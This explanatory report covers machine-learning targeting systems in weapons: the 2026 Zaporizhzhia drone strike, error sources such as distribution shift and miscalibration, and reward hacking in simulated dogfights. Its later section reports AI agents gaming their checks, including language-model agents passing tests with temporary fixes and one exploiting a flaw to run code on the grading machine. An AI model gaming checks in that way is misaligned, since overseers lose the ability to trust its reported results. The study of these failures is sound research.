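# Unexpected behaviour and cyber subversion of machine-learning targeting systems in weapons

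## How learned components find and select targets

Machine-learning targeting systems are weapons and military software that use a model trained on example data, rather than hand-written rules, to help find, identify or rank targets. Some steer a munition, while others mark targets on a map or list them for a person, who then decides what to do. Automatic target recognition is decades old, but the war between Russia and Ukraine has brought machine-learning versions into cheap drones used in large numbers.

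The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which studies arms control for governments, set out the two main worries about such systems in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017). The first is that machine-learning systems "sometimes behave in unexpected or unanticipated ways", which Vignard counted as part of their power as well as a risk. The second is that cyber operations could exploit machine learning to produce "an undesirable or even unlawful effect". An adversary might deceive the sensors or tamper with the training data, so that a weapon strikes civilians, critical infrastructure or the side that fielded it. The worries compound each other because operators who are used to surprising behaviour lose one sign that a weapon is broken or that someone has tampered with it.

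The risks from unexpected behaviour and cyber subversion depend on which parts of a system learned their behaviour and which parts a programmer wrote. A strike in the summer of 2026 is a useful case to study, partly because neither problem explains it very well.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Operators had sent the drone to that station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks then selected the point to hit.

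Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators provided the evidence that no pilot was involved, and The New York Times published their findings in August. Meduza's summary of that investigation, *NYT*, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for a control link, and that none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that sell for a few hundred dollars.

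A missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can fly a pre-programmed route without one. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia tests a new AI weapon. There are first victims") makes this point and puts more weight on the contents of the computer module, which had no encryption. Investigators reported finding terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to strike.

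This evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from one party to the war, and the two drones that reporters photographed were not the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, if the findings hold up.

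Earlier reports are consistent with this account. On 3 July, Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) relayed a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russian forces were using an AI version of the Molniya drone in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), this version carries only a camera and an onboard computer, which navigate, search for a target and guide the drone on its final run.

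### Training, weights and confidence

A programmer can write rules for holding an altitude, but engineers train a model to recognise a propane tank because nobody has managed to write down, pixel by pixel, what one looks like from every angle and in every light.

The model is a very long formula that takes the brightness and colour of each pixel in an image and produces a set of scores. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine how much each part of the input counts towards each score. A small model of the sort that runs on a drone has a few million weights. Before training, their values are more or less random, so the scores are too.

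Training uses images that people (or a simulator) have already labelled. The computer runs an image through the formula, compares the scores with the correct label and works out a single number, the loss, that grows with the size of the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

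After many thousands of repetitions the loss stops falling, and the engineers save the weights and load them onto the weapon. The saved file contains millions of numbers and no readable rule such as "a long barrel means a tank". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) contrasts such systems with conventional autonomous weapons, which typically follow fixed rules, and counts their opacity among the new problems for regulators.

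The training examples matter as much as the formula. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that the models fit on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. A Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Rzeczpospolita judged that the Molniya's makers had trained it in virtual reality. If so, the model learned to recognise tanks from rendered scenes, and it is unclear how well it recognises real ones. The next section covers error rates in unfamiliar conditions.

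A common method computes confidence scores by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each of the model's raw outputs and dividing each result by their sum, so that the scores add up to one. For example, if a model with three classes gives a vehicle raw outputs of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car", the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the software reports "tank, confidence 0.67".

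A score of 0.67 for "tank" can be read as a 67 percent chance that the vehicle is a tank only if someone has checked, on data like those the weapon will encounter in use, that about two in three objects with that score are tanks. The model also divides the total score only among the classes on its list, so a combine harvester will come out as some mixture of tank, truck and car unless the list includes "none of these".

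### From sensor to strike

CSIS describes automatic target recognition as a three-step process of detection, classification and tracking. A weapon needs further steps around these, and learned parts alternate with programmed ones.

Targeting begins with a sensor. On cheap drones this is usually a camera, but infrared, radar and microphones are also used. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the image before any software processes it. **Detection** marks regions of the image that may contain something of interest, and **classification** assigns each region a class and a confidence score. Both steps are learned, and many current models do both in a single pass.

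The software then discards any detection that scores below a **threshold**, a programmed number that a person chooses. At a threshold of 0.6, the software reports the vehicle in the example above as a tank, but at 0.7 it ignores the vehicle. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (reports of a target where there is none), while raising it produces more false negatives (real targets that the system misses). For a given model, no change to the threshold reduces both, so the choice reflects how the deployer (the party that fields the system) weighs a wasted munition or a dead bystander against a missed target.

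Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because most things on a battlefield are not targets. Suppose a camera passes over 10,000 objects, ten of them tanks, and the model finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1.6 percent of everything else. It will report nine real tanks and about 160 false ones. The 1.6 percent is the false-positive rate that CSIS gives for Zvook, but CSIS does not specify what it is a percentage of. Most of Zvook's alarms could be false if the rate is a share of all the sounds the system screens, but nearly all of them are real if it is a share of alarms.

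A deployer with plenty of cheap weapons may tolerate frequent targeting errors. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (in English, "Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation from November 2026, argues that even a 25 percent error rate would not hold Russia back, because the number of weapons makes up for it. The figure is hypothetical. The reasoning seems right if only destroyed targets count, but it ignores whatever the weapons hit when they err.

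**Tracking** links detections from one video frame to the next, so that the weapon follows one object instead of starting afresh many times a second. A tracker may be learned, programmed or both. Tracking filters out some errors, because a false detection that vanishes in the next frame never becomes a track. It can also fail even when detection works. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then veered away at the last moment.

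**Selection** decides which of the tracked objects to strike. It often follows a short programmed rule, such as to strike objects of certain classes inside a set area, nearest first. The model in ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that fits many types of drone, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks, according to CSIS. The rule deserves separate attention because it could use the "civilian car" class either to keep cars off the target list or to put them on it, with identical model weights.

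**Engagement** is the final run and the detonation. It relies mostly on conventional control software; ZIR's developer, for instance, uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. Navigating to the target area is an old problem. Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing stored images of the terrain with the view from an onboard camera in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The equipment for this once weighed about 20 kilograms in a Russian cruise missile but now fits on a board the size of a credit card, and newer versions also use AI to match the images.

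In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station, loaded the terrain images, decided which objects the model should learn to recognise and launched the drone. The drone navigated by camera and selected an aim point among the objects in view. According to the fullest account, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building in its path, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering underneath.

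Nothing in this suggests that the model mistook something for a propane tank. People sent a drone that had learned to find such tanks to a place that had them, and it headed for them. The petrol station was a deliberate choice too. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russian forces had used another AI-guided drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. The harm came from a human decision about what to strike and from a navigation failure. A log of the drone's last detections could still overturn that reading, and the published accounts do not explain why the drone flew too low. But a more accurate classifier would probably not have saved anyone, and if the drone had cleared the building, it would have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station in a city.

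### Weapons that select and software that advises

Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a human operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard definition. In 2026, government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention, where states are negotiating possible limits, agreed on similar wording for lethal systems. Neither definition mentions machine learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that landmines and missile-interception systems qualify under the standard definition, and they consider it too broad to be much use in debate.

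The Molniya, as investigators describe it, meets this definition even though people picked the petrol station, because nobody intervened between launch and impact. The term "fully autonomous", used in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is too loosely defined to support much of an argument. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, reserves "true end-to-end" autonomy for a machine that receives only a goal, then plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. Bondar and Mande wrote that no one had fielded a weapon that met this standard, but also that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

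Most drones with machine vision do less than the Molniya. A human operator selects the target on a screen, and software, which may use a learned model, tracks it during the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Meduza notes that this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war until now.

Decision-support systems, such as the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta, gather reports and sensor feeds into a common picture for commanders but do not fire weapons themselves. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant strikes the civilian unless something stops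 it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

It is unclear how much protection that person provides. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can reduce the operator to a passive approver. The same system can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects targets, but in manual mode the operator decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. Bondar and Mande would also count the software that directs drones as a weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. Vignard noted that the manipulations she described for weapons could also work on decision aids.

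### What the law asks about a target

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, imposes three basic rules on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. The main treaty text for these rules is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction:** the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
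- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

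A class label such as "propane tank" describes shape and appearance, and does not directly establish whether an object is a lawful target. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. That depends on who uses the fuel and for what, which a camera on an approaching drone cannot show. Proportionality also depends on who is nearby. If the people who launched the Molniya made any such assessment, they had to make it before take-off, because without a radio link nobody could call the drone back.

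## Errors in conditions unlike the training data

Engineers usually test a target recognition model on labelled images kept out of training. These images typically come from the same cameras, flights and seasons as the training images, so accuracy on them predicts performance only in similar conditions. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model processes in use **distribution shift**. On a battlefield, snow, a new camera angle, a different town or a tank with a cage welded over its turret can all cause it.

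Ordinary training does little to prevent these errors because it only reduces the average loss on the training examples. Two sets of weights can have the same average loss and still give different outputs for images unlike the training data, and nothing in the procedure favours the set that is more accurate on those images.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that started with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The program then received data from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

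The 90 percent in that headline was the model's confidence in its answers, most of which were wrong, and not a test result. Simpson did not say how many images the trial used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change caused the errors. Later experiments varied such conditions separately.

### Angle, altitude and weather

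Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, isolated the effect of viewing angle. Shaya trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The number of training images stayed the same, and only the radar's downward angle varied. Networks trained at a single angle identified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles correctly at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The last figure is not directly comparable with Simpson's identical figure, because accuracy depends on how many classes there are to choose from.

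Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a 15-degree gap, networks trained on one angle averaged 57.9 percent and those trained on three averaged 56.3 percent. Using more images at every angle might help, but Shaya did not test that.

Infrared detectors on drones also perform worse on images unlike their training data. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector at the Dutch research institute TNO on infrared images from three drone collections. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects missed vehicles, false alarms and how tightly the detector's boxes fit. The detector scored 63.3 on held-back images from the same collections and 50.8 on a fourth collection that looked much like them. It scored 25.6 on a fifth collection,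 filmed from 5 to 20 metres up instead of roughly 40 to 120.

Some collections are harder than others, so a lower score does not prove that unfamiliarity was the cause. Eker and colleagues also added real infrared images from the two new collections to the training data, which separates the two explanations. The scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity seems to explain all of the first drop and about 70 percent of the second.

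The worst result comes from satellite images of tiny ships. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports how well the pixels that one detector marked overlapped with the true target pixels, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The detector scored 0.608 on one commonly used image collection and 0.001 on the satellite images.

Weather is harder to study because few photographs show the same vehicle in different amounts of snow. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, simulated snow by scattering small grey dots over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. They trained only the final layer of a general-purpose image model, using 16 photographs of each type. This raised accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, but the share of its clear-image accuracy that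 the model kept in simulated snow, averaged over all amounts of snow, fell from 54 to 36 percent.

The extra training slightly improved the model's accuracy in simulated snow, although the figures seem to show a decline. Multiplying them out gives an average accuracy of about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after. Accuracy on clear photographs rose by 32 points, so a deployer who looked only at the clear-weather score would badly overestimate the improvement in snow.

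These systems sometimes work in snow. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a January demonstration in which a Swedish drone found, ranked and struck an armoured vehicle over snow, using a map that people had drawn. One success shows that the task is possible but provides almost no evidence of how often the drone would fail.

### Recognition by background

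A model can also score well for the wrong reason. If tanks in the training images always stand on grass and trucks always stand on tarmac, the background predicts the label as well as the vehicle does, and the model will learn to use it. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

In MSTAR, the standard public test for radar recognition of military vehicles, the ground around a vehicle helps reveal its type. The test contains ten vehicle types, and modern networks identify about 99 percent of its test images correctly. Shaya blanked out the central part of every image, including the whole vehicle, and left only a thin frame of ground around the edge. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

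That result proves that the ground in MSTAR images can be used to identify the vehicle, but not that a network with access to the whole image relies on it. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya recounts, is better evidence of such reliance. They took a classifier that had trained on whole images and scored 98 percent, then altered only the test images. Removing the surroundings cut its accuracy to 33 percent, and hiding the vehicle cut it to 27 percent. The classifier had not trained on images with blanked-out regions, so the drops somewhat exaggerate its dependence on each part, but the surroundings evidently mattered almost as much as the vehicle. Other researchers had warned about the shared backgrounds in MSTAR as early as 2004.

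Shaya's newer collection, the one with 40 civilian vehicles, covers several kinds of terrain, so it can be used to test the effect of changing the background. The networks trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, where they reached 96.8 percent. In factory, urban and woodland scenes they reached 22.8 percent. Blanking out most of the background in both training and testing raised that to 30.8 percent, so the background was misleading the networks in new places.

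The background explains only a small part of the fall, though. With most of the background removed, accuracy still dropped from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. Some ground remained visible around each vehicle, and 29 of the 40 types appeared in training on sandstone only, so the networks had little chance to learn how those vehicles look elsewhere. Shaya also tried a specialised model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background slightly more and scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

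### Scarce military data

The obvious remedy for these errors is more varied training data, which is harder to collect for weapons than for driverless cars. Carmakers can send out more cars with cameras, but an air force cannot photograph an opponent's missile launchers from every side in every season. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, blamed this kind of brittleness on training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Militaries often have a lot of overhead imagery but very little imagery of other kinds.

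Public data is a poor substitute for military data when training detectors. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on 80 new videos from a French military site and from snowy ground near Kongsberg in Norway. Only the project's European consortium had the videos, so no public model could have trained on them. The task was fairly easy because the detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a bus. Even so, the best detector scored only 29.3 out of 100 for average precision. For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 on a stricter version of the score.

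Some of this comes from how the test was scored. Models that knew only civilian vehicles sometimes drew a box around a tank but left out the gun barrel, which lowered their scores. Liezenga and colleagues note that the barrel may not matter much to a soldier who needs to know that a vehicle is there. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best model's score on aerial views from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered its score on ground-level views from 29.7 to 21.9, and the team concluded that training on military data remains crucial.

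Such data is becoming less scarce. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to train targeting models. But all of this footage comes from one war, and a model could learn the fields of eastern Ukraine just as Shaya's networks learned sandstone. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the US Army trains its drone target recognition on images from a range of environments and plans a live flight test at Yuma in Arizona. Good results in the desert there would be weak evidence of how well the system works in fog or snow.

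Synthetic images fill part of the gap. Eker and colleagues converted ordinary colour photographs into artificial infrared images and added them to the training set, which raised the score on the low-altitude collection from 25.6 to as much as 40.6. Converting the photographs to greyscale instead raised it to 33.7, so much of the benefit came from training the detector on the new viewpoint and scenery. Training on real infrared images gave a far better score of 52.3.

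Gaps in the data also lead a network to give wrong answers, which do more harm than no answer would. Shaya simulated a reference library with images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle. The network had seen another ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9.0 percent of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at the test angle, and assigned 89.5 percent to one of the other 30. It correctly identified 68.6 percent of the images of the 30 types in the library, so an operator could easily conclude that it worked at that angle.

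### High confidence in wrong answers

A model's confidence score often does not fall when an image is unlike the training data, which makes wrong answers more dangerous. This is partly because of the formula for the score. In the earlier example, raw outputs of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car" gave a confidence of 0.67 for "tank". If an unfamiliar image, perhaps with harsher contrast, tripled all three outputs to 6, 3 and 0, the confidence would rise to 0.95. The formula uses only the differences between the outputs and includes no comparison of the image with the training images.

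Confidence scores are **calibrated** if they match the actual rate of correct answers. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 25 percent of the time, like the one Simpson described, has a calibration error of 0.65.

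In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images by type of scene. As they added thicker artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 84 percent to 34 percent and then to 15 percent. Low accuracy is expected under complete cloud cover, since nobody can see the scene, but the models' confidence did not fall as much as their accuracy. Average calibration error was below 0.04 on clear images and ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, depending on the model.

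The usual repairs failed. One is to divide the raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of clear images. Under moderate cloud, this changed the average error of the models trained on satellite or aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403. Another is to pass the least confident tenth of the answers to a person. This made the remaining answers more accurate on clear images but gave no benefit under heavy cloud, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. A different type of final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

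The images showed types of scene rather than military targets, and the cloud was artificial. Lehmann and colleagues also kept most of each model fixed and trained only the last part, so a fully retrained model might behave differently. But the Air Force program failed in the same direction, and relying on a confidence threshold as the main safeguard in a weapon would be unwise.

Information from outside the model may work better. Shaya proposes that software compare the angle of each radar image with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This seems sensible and easy to do, since the system always has data on where its sensor was pointing. It would catch a failure like the Air Force's if angle was the cause. But no instrument on a drone measures whether a town is unfamiliar or a tank has been modified.

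### From error rates to false alarms

Even a modest shift can do a lot of damage when targets are rare. Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. It detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. On average it flags 9.5 real targets and 19.8 wrong ones (2 percent of 990), so about a third of its alerts are right. In general,

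share of alerts that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. If bad weather lowers detection to 80 percent and raises false positives to 5 percent, the system flags 8 real targets and 49.5 wrong ones, and only about 14 percent of its alerts are right.

| Conditions | Targets per 1,000 objects | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alerts that are right | Overall accuracy |
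|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 500 | 95% | 2% | 98% | 96.5% |
| Battlefield, familiar conditions | 10 | 95% | 2% | 32% | 98% |
| Battlefield, bad weather | 10 | 80% | 5% | 14% | 95% |

The first row adds a test range where half of the objects are targets, as can easily happen when engineers want many examples of both targets and non-targets. The second row uses the same model, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from 98 to 32 percent because targets are rare there. Overall accuracy barely reflects these changes. It even rises between the first two rows, and a system that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on the battlefield.

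An operator could raise the threshold, but engineers choose it using a model's scores on test images, and after a shift the same threshold produces different error rates. Without labelled data from the new conditions, the operator cannot know the new rates.

### Failures that tests do not foresee

Engineers could list the causes described so far in advance and test for them, but Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, argues that some failures cannot be anticipated in this way. Autonomous systems work as intended only if the data they collect in use is complete, accurate and similar to the data used in development and testing. War is too varied to guarantee this, and an adversary may deliberately supply false data, so tests cover only a sample of the conditions a system will meet. People who deploy these systems can therefore be sure that failures will occur, but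 cannot say which ones.

Holland Michel told Popular Science, in *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, that complex algorithms could have failure points "that nobody could have anticipated with existing testing techniques". The article gives the example of an infrared sensor that reads a cluster of hot radiators as a group of people. If that error never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to look out for it. The article also describes a real video demonstration from October 2020, in which a sensor company's executive presented software that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

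The argument is convincing about particular failures but less so about kinds of failure. Anyone can predict that an infrared model will have trouble with warm objects that were absent from its training data, even if nobody thinks of radiators. The Air Force failure is of a kind that engineers now know well, and a test from a second angle would have exposed it before deployment. UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but "unforeseeable" is too strong if it covers everything in this section. Still, even a long list of known kinds gives no upper limit on how often unlisted kinds will occur. The later section on testing discusses how many trials a test needs to support such a limit.

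### Comparison with human error

People misidentify targets too, so a weapon that makes errors could still be better than the soldier it replaces. Two recent cases give this argument some support.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Tech Policy Press reports that a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to an outdated intelligence database, which had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI for the outdated data. In January 2024, a hostile drone killed US troops at a base called Tower 22. The defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone, according to preliminary reports cited in *Drone that killed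 US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

Such cases prove that people make terrible mistakes, but not that models make fewer. Showing that would require error rates for both on the same task, which are rarely published. The best-known comparison involves Maven, the American decision-support system. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

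These figures describe only whatever models Maven used in 2024 or earlier. They also don't show how well the analysts did in the same bad weather, which is the most important comparison here. People presumably do worse in snow too, and the gap could be wider or narrower there. The available figures favour the analysts, although Maven's advantage was meant to be speed. A newer estimate from the front is no better. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it suited large offensives against targets in the open.

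Average error rates also don't measure how errors spread. Two analysts who struggle to identify a snow-covered truck will often make different mistakes, and one may correct the other, whereas ten thousand drones with the same weights will all make the same mistake about the same image. Human errors can also spread this way, as the Minab database entry did for a decade, but shared errors become normal when a deployer copies one model onto every weapon.

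Matviyuk's company and the other Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. This protects civilians best when the operator has information that the model lacks. If both rely on the same video blurred by fog, the operator may well err when the model does.

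## Unforeseen tactics, learning during use and interacting systems

A weapon can identify every object correctly and still behave in a way its makers did not expect. Its training may have rewarded a tactic nobody intended, its model may have kept changing after approval, or it may have reacted to another automated system. Experiments have produced many unintended tactics, but there is far less evidence about weapons that learn in use or react to each other.

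### Tactics learned from reward

The target recognition models described so far learned from labelled images. Nobody can label the correct position of a control stick for every instant of a dogfight, so engineers train software pilots by **reinforcement learning**. The software, known as an agent, tries out actions in a simulator, and a programmed formula, the reward, scores the results. Training then changes the agent's weights to raise

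expected total reward = average, over many simulated fights, of the rewards added up over each fight

The agent is trained only to maximise reward, so if the formula leaves out something the designers took for granted, such as bringing the aircraft home, the agent loses no reward by sacrificing the aircraft. Researchers call it **reward hacking** when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the flaw may lie in the reward itself or in a simulator that permits things its designers thought it ruled out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously.

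The best-known military example comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in August 2020. Agents from eight companies flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning agent, built by the small company Heron Systems, flew straight at its opponent, fired and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Training rules normally bar human pilots from facing off directly or coming within 500 feet of each other, to prevent accidents. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may also fly into the debris. Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, and the pilot never fired a shot.

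The contest's scoring helps explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules from the point of view of Lockheed Martin's team, which came second. An aircraft inflicted damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

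At 2,500 feet this gives 0.2, and at 1,000 feet it gives 0.8, so closing in quadrupled the damage. The fight ended when either aircraft ran out of health, so debris could not affect the result, and the score did not penalise near misses.

The tactic could make sense for a cheap drone, which may be worth losing to destroy an enemy fighter, but it would be reckless with a person on board. The 5–0 result is weak evidence about real combat because the simulator gave agents the opponent's position and speed without any sensor noise. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, told Verdict that the winner might have been exploiting "some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered.

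Lockheed's agent shows more directly how training choices produce tactics. It combined three separately trained sets of weights with a fourth that switched between them. One of the three had a reward term for getting behind the opponent, and it learned to do so. For the other two, the team replaced this term with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing, and they learned to fire from every direction, including head-on. Pope and colleagues attribute the head-on passes to the missing term, though the training of these two also began from different positions, which may explain some of the difference.

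The engineers also made both aircraft ten times harder to destroy during some of the training, to give the agent more practice at gun range, and gave the agent no information about the opponent's remaining health. In the final, the agent scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, and it appeared to break off inside 800 feet to seek a better position, even when the opponent was nearly destroyed. Pope and colleagues suspect that through these choices they had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

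Recent work suggests that better methods reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. They found that the frequency of hacking depended on how closely the reward matched the true goal. Under controlled conditions, they reduced hacking by at most 54.6 percent with their countermeasures, and they expected more difficulty in practice.

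Newer agents built on language models do it too. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests whether such agents can repair failures in computer systems, reports agents that aimed to pass the checks with a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run code on the grading machine. These agents are not weapons, and neither this work nor the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected can show how often a weapon would do something similar. But both are evidence that the problem is not limited to the simple agents of 2020.

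### From simulation to the X-62A

Machine-learning agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and then flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, head-on, at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the series.

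The agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Some of those victories may therefore have relied on turns that would break a real jet. The team added structural limits before live flights began, and safety pilots never had to take control from the agents in the flights leading up to the dogfights. The results of the dogfights are secret.

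Human pilots usually stay well inside such limits in case something goes wrong. Dharna and colleagues observe that agents trained for the best average result tend to use up this margin. In their example, Diplodocus, an agent playing England in the board game Diplomacy, abandoned its entire homeland, a risk that experts avoid. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

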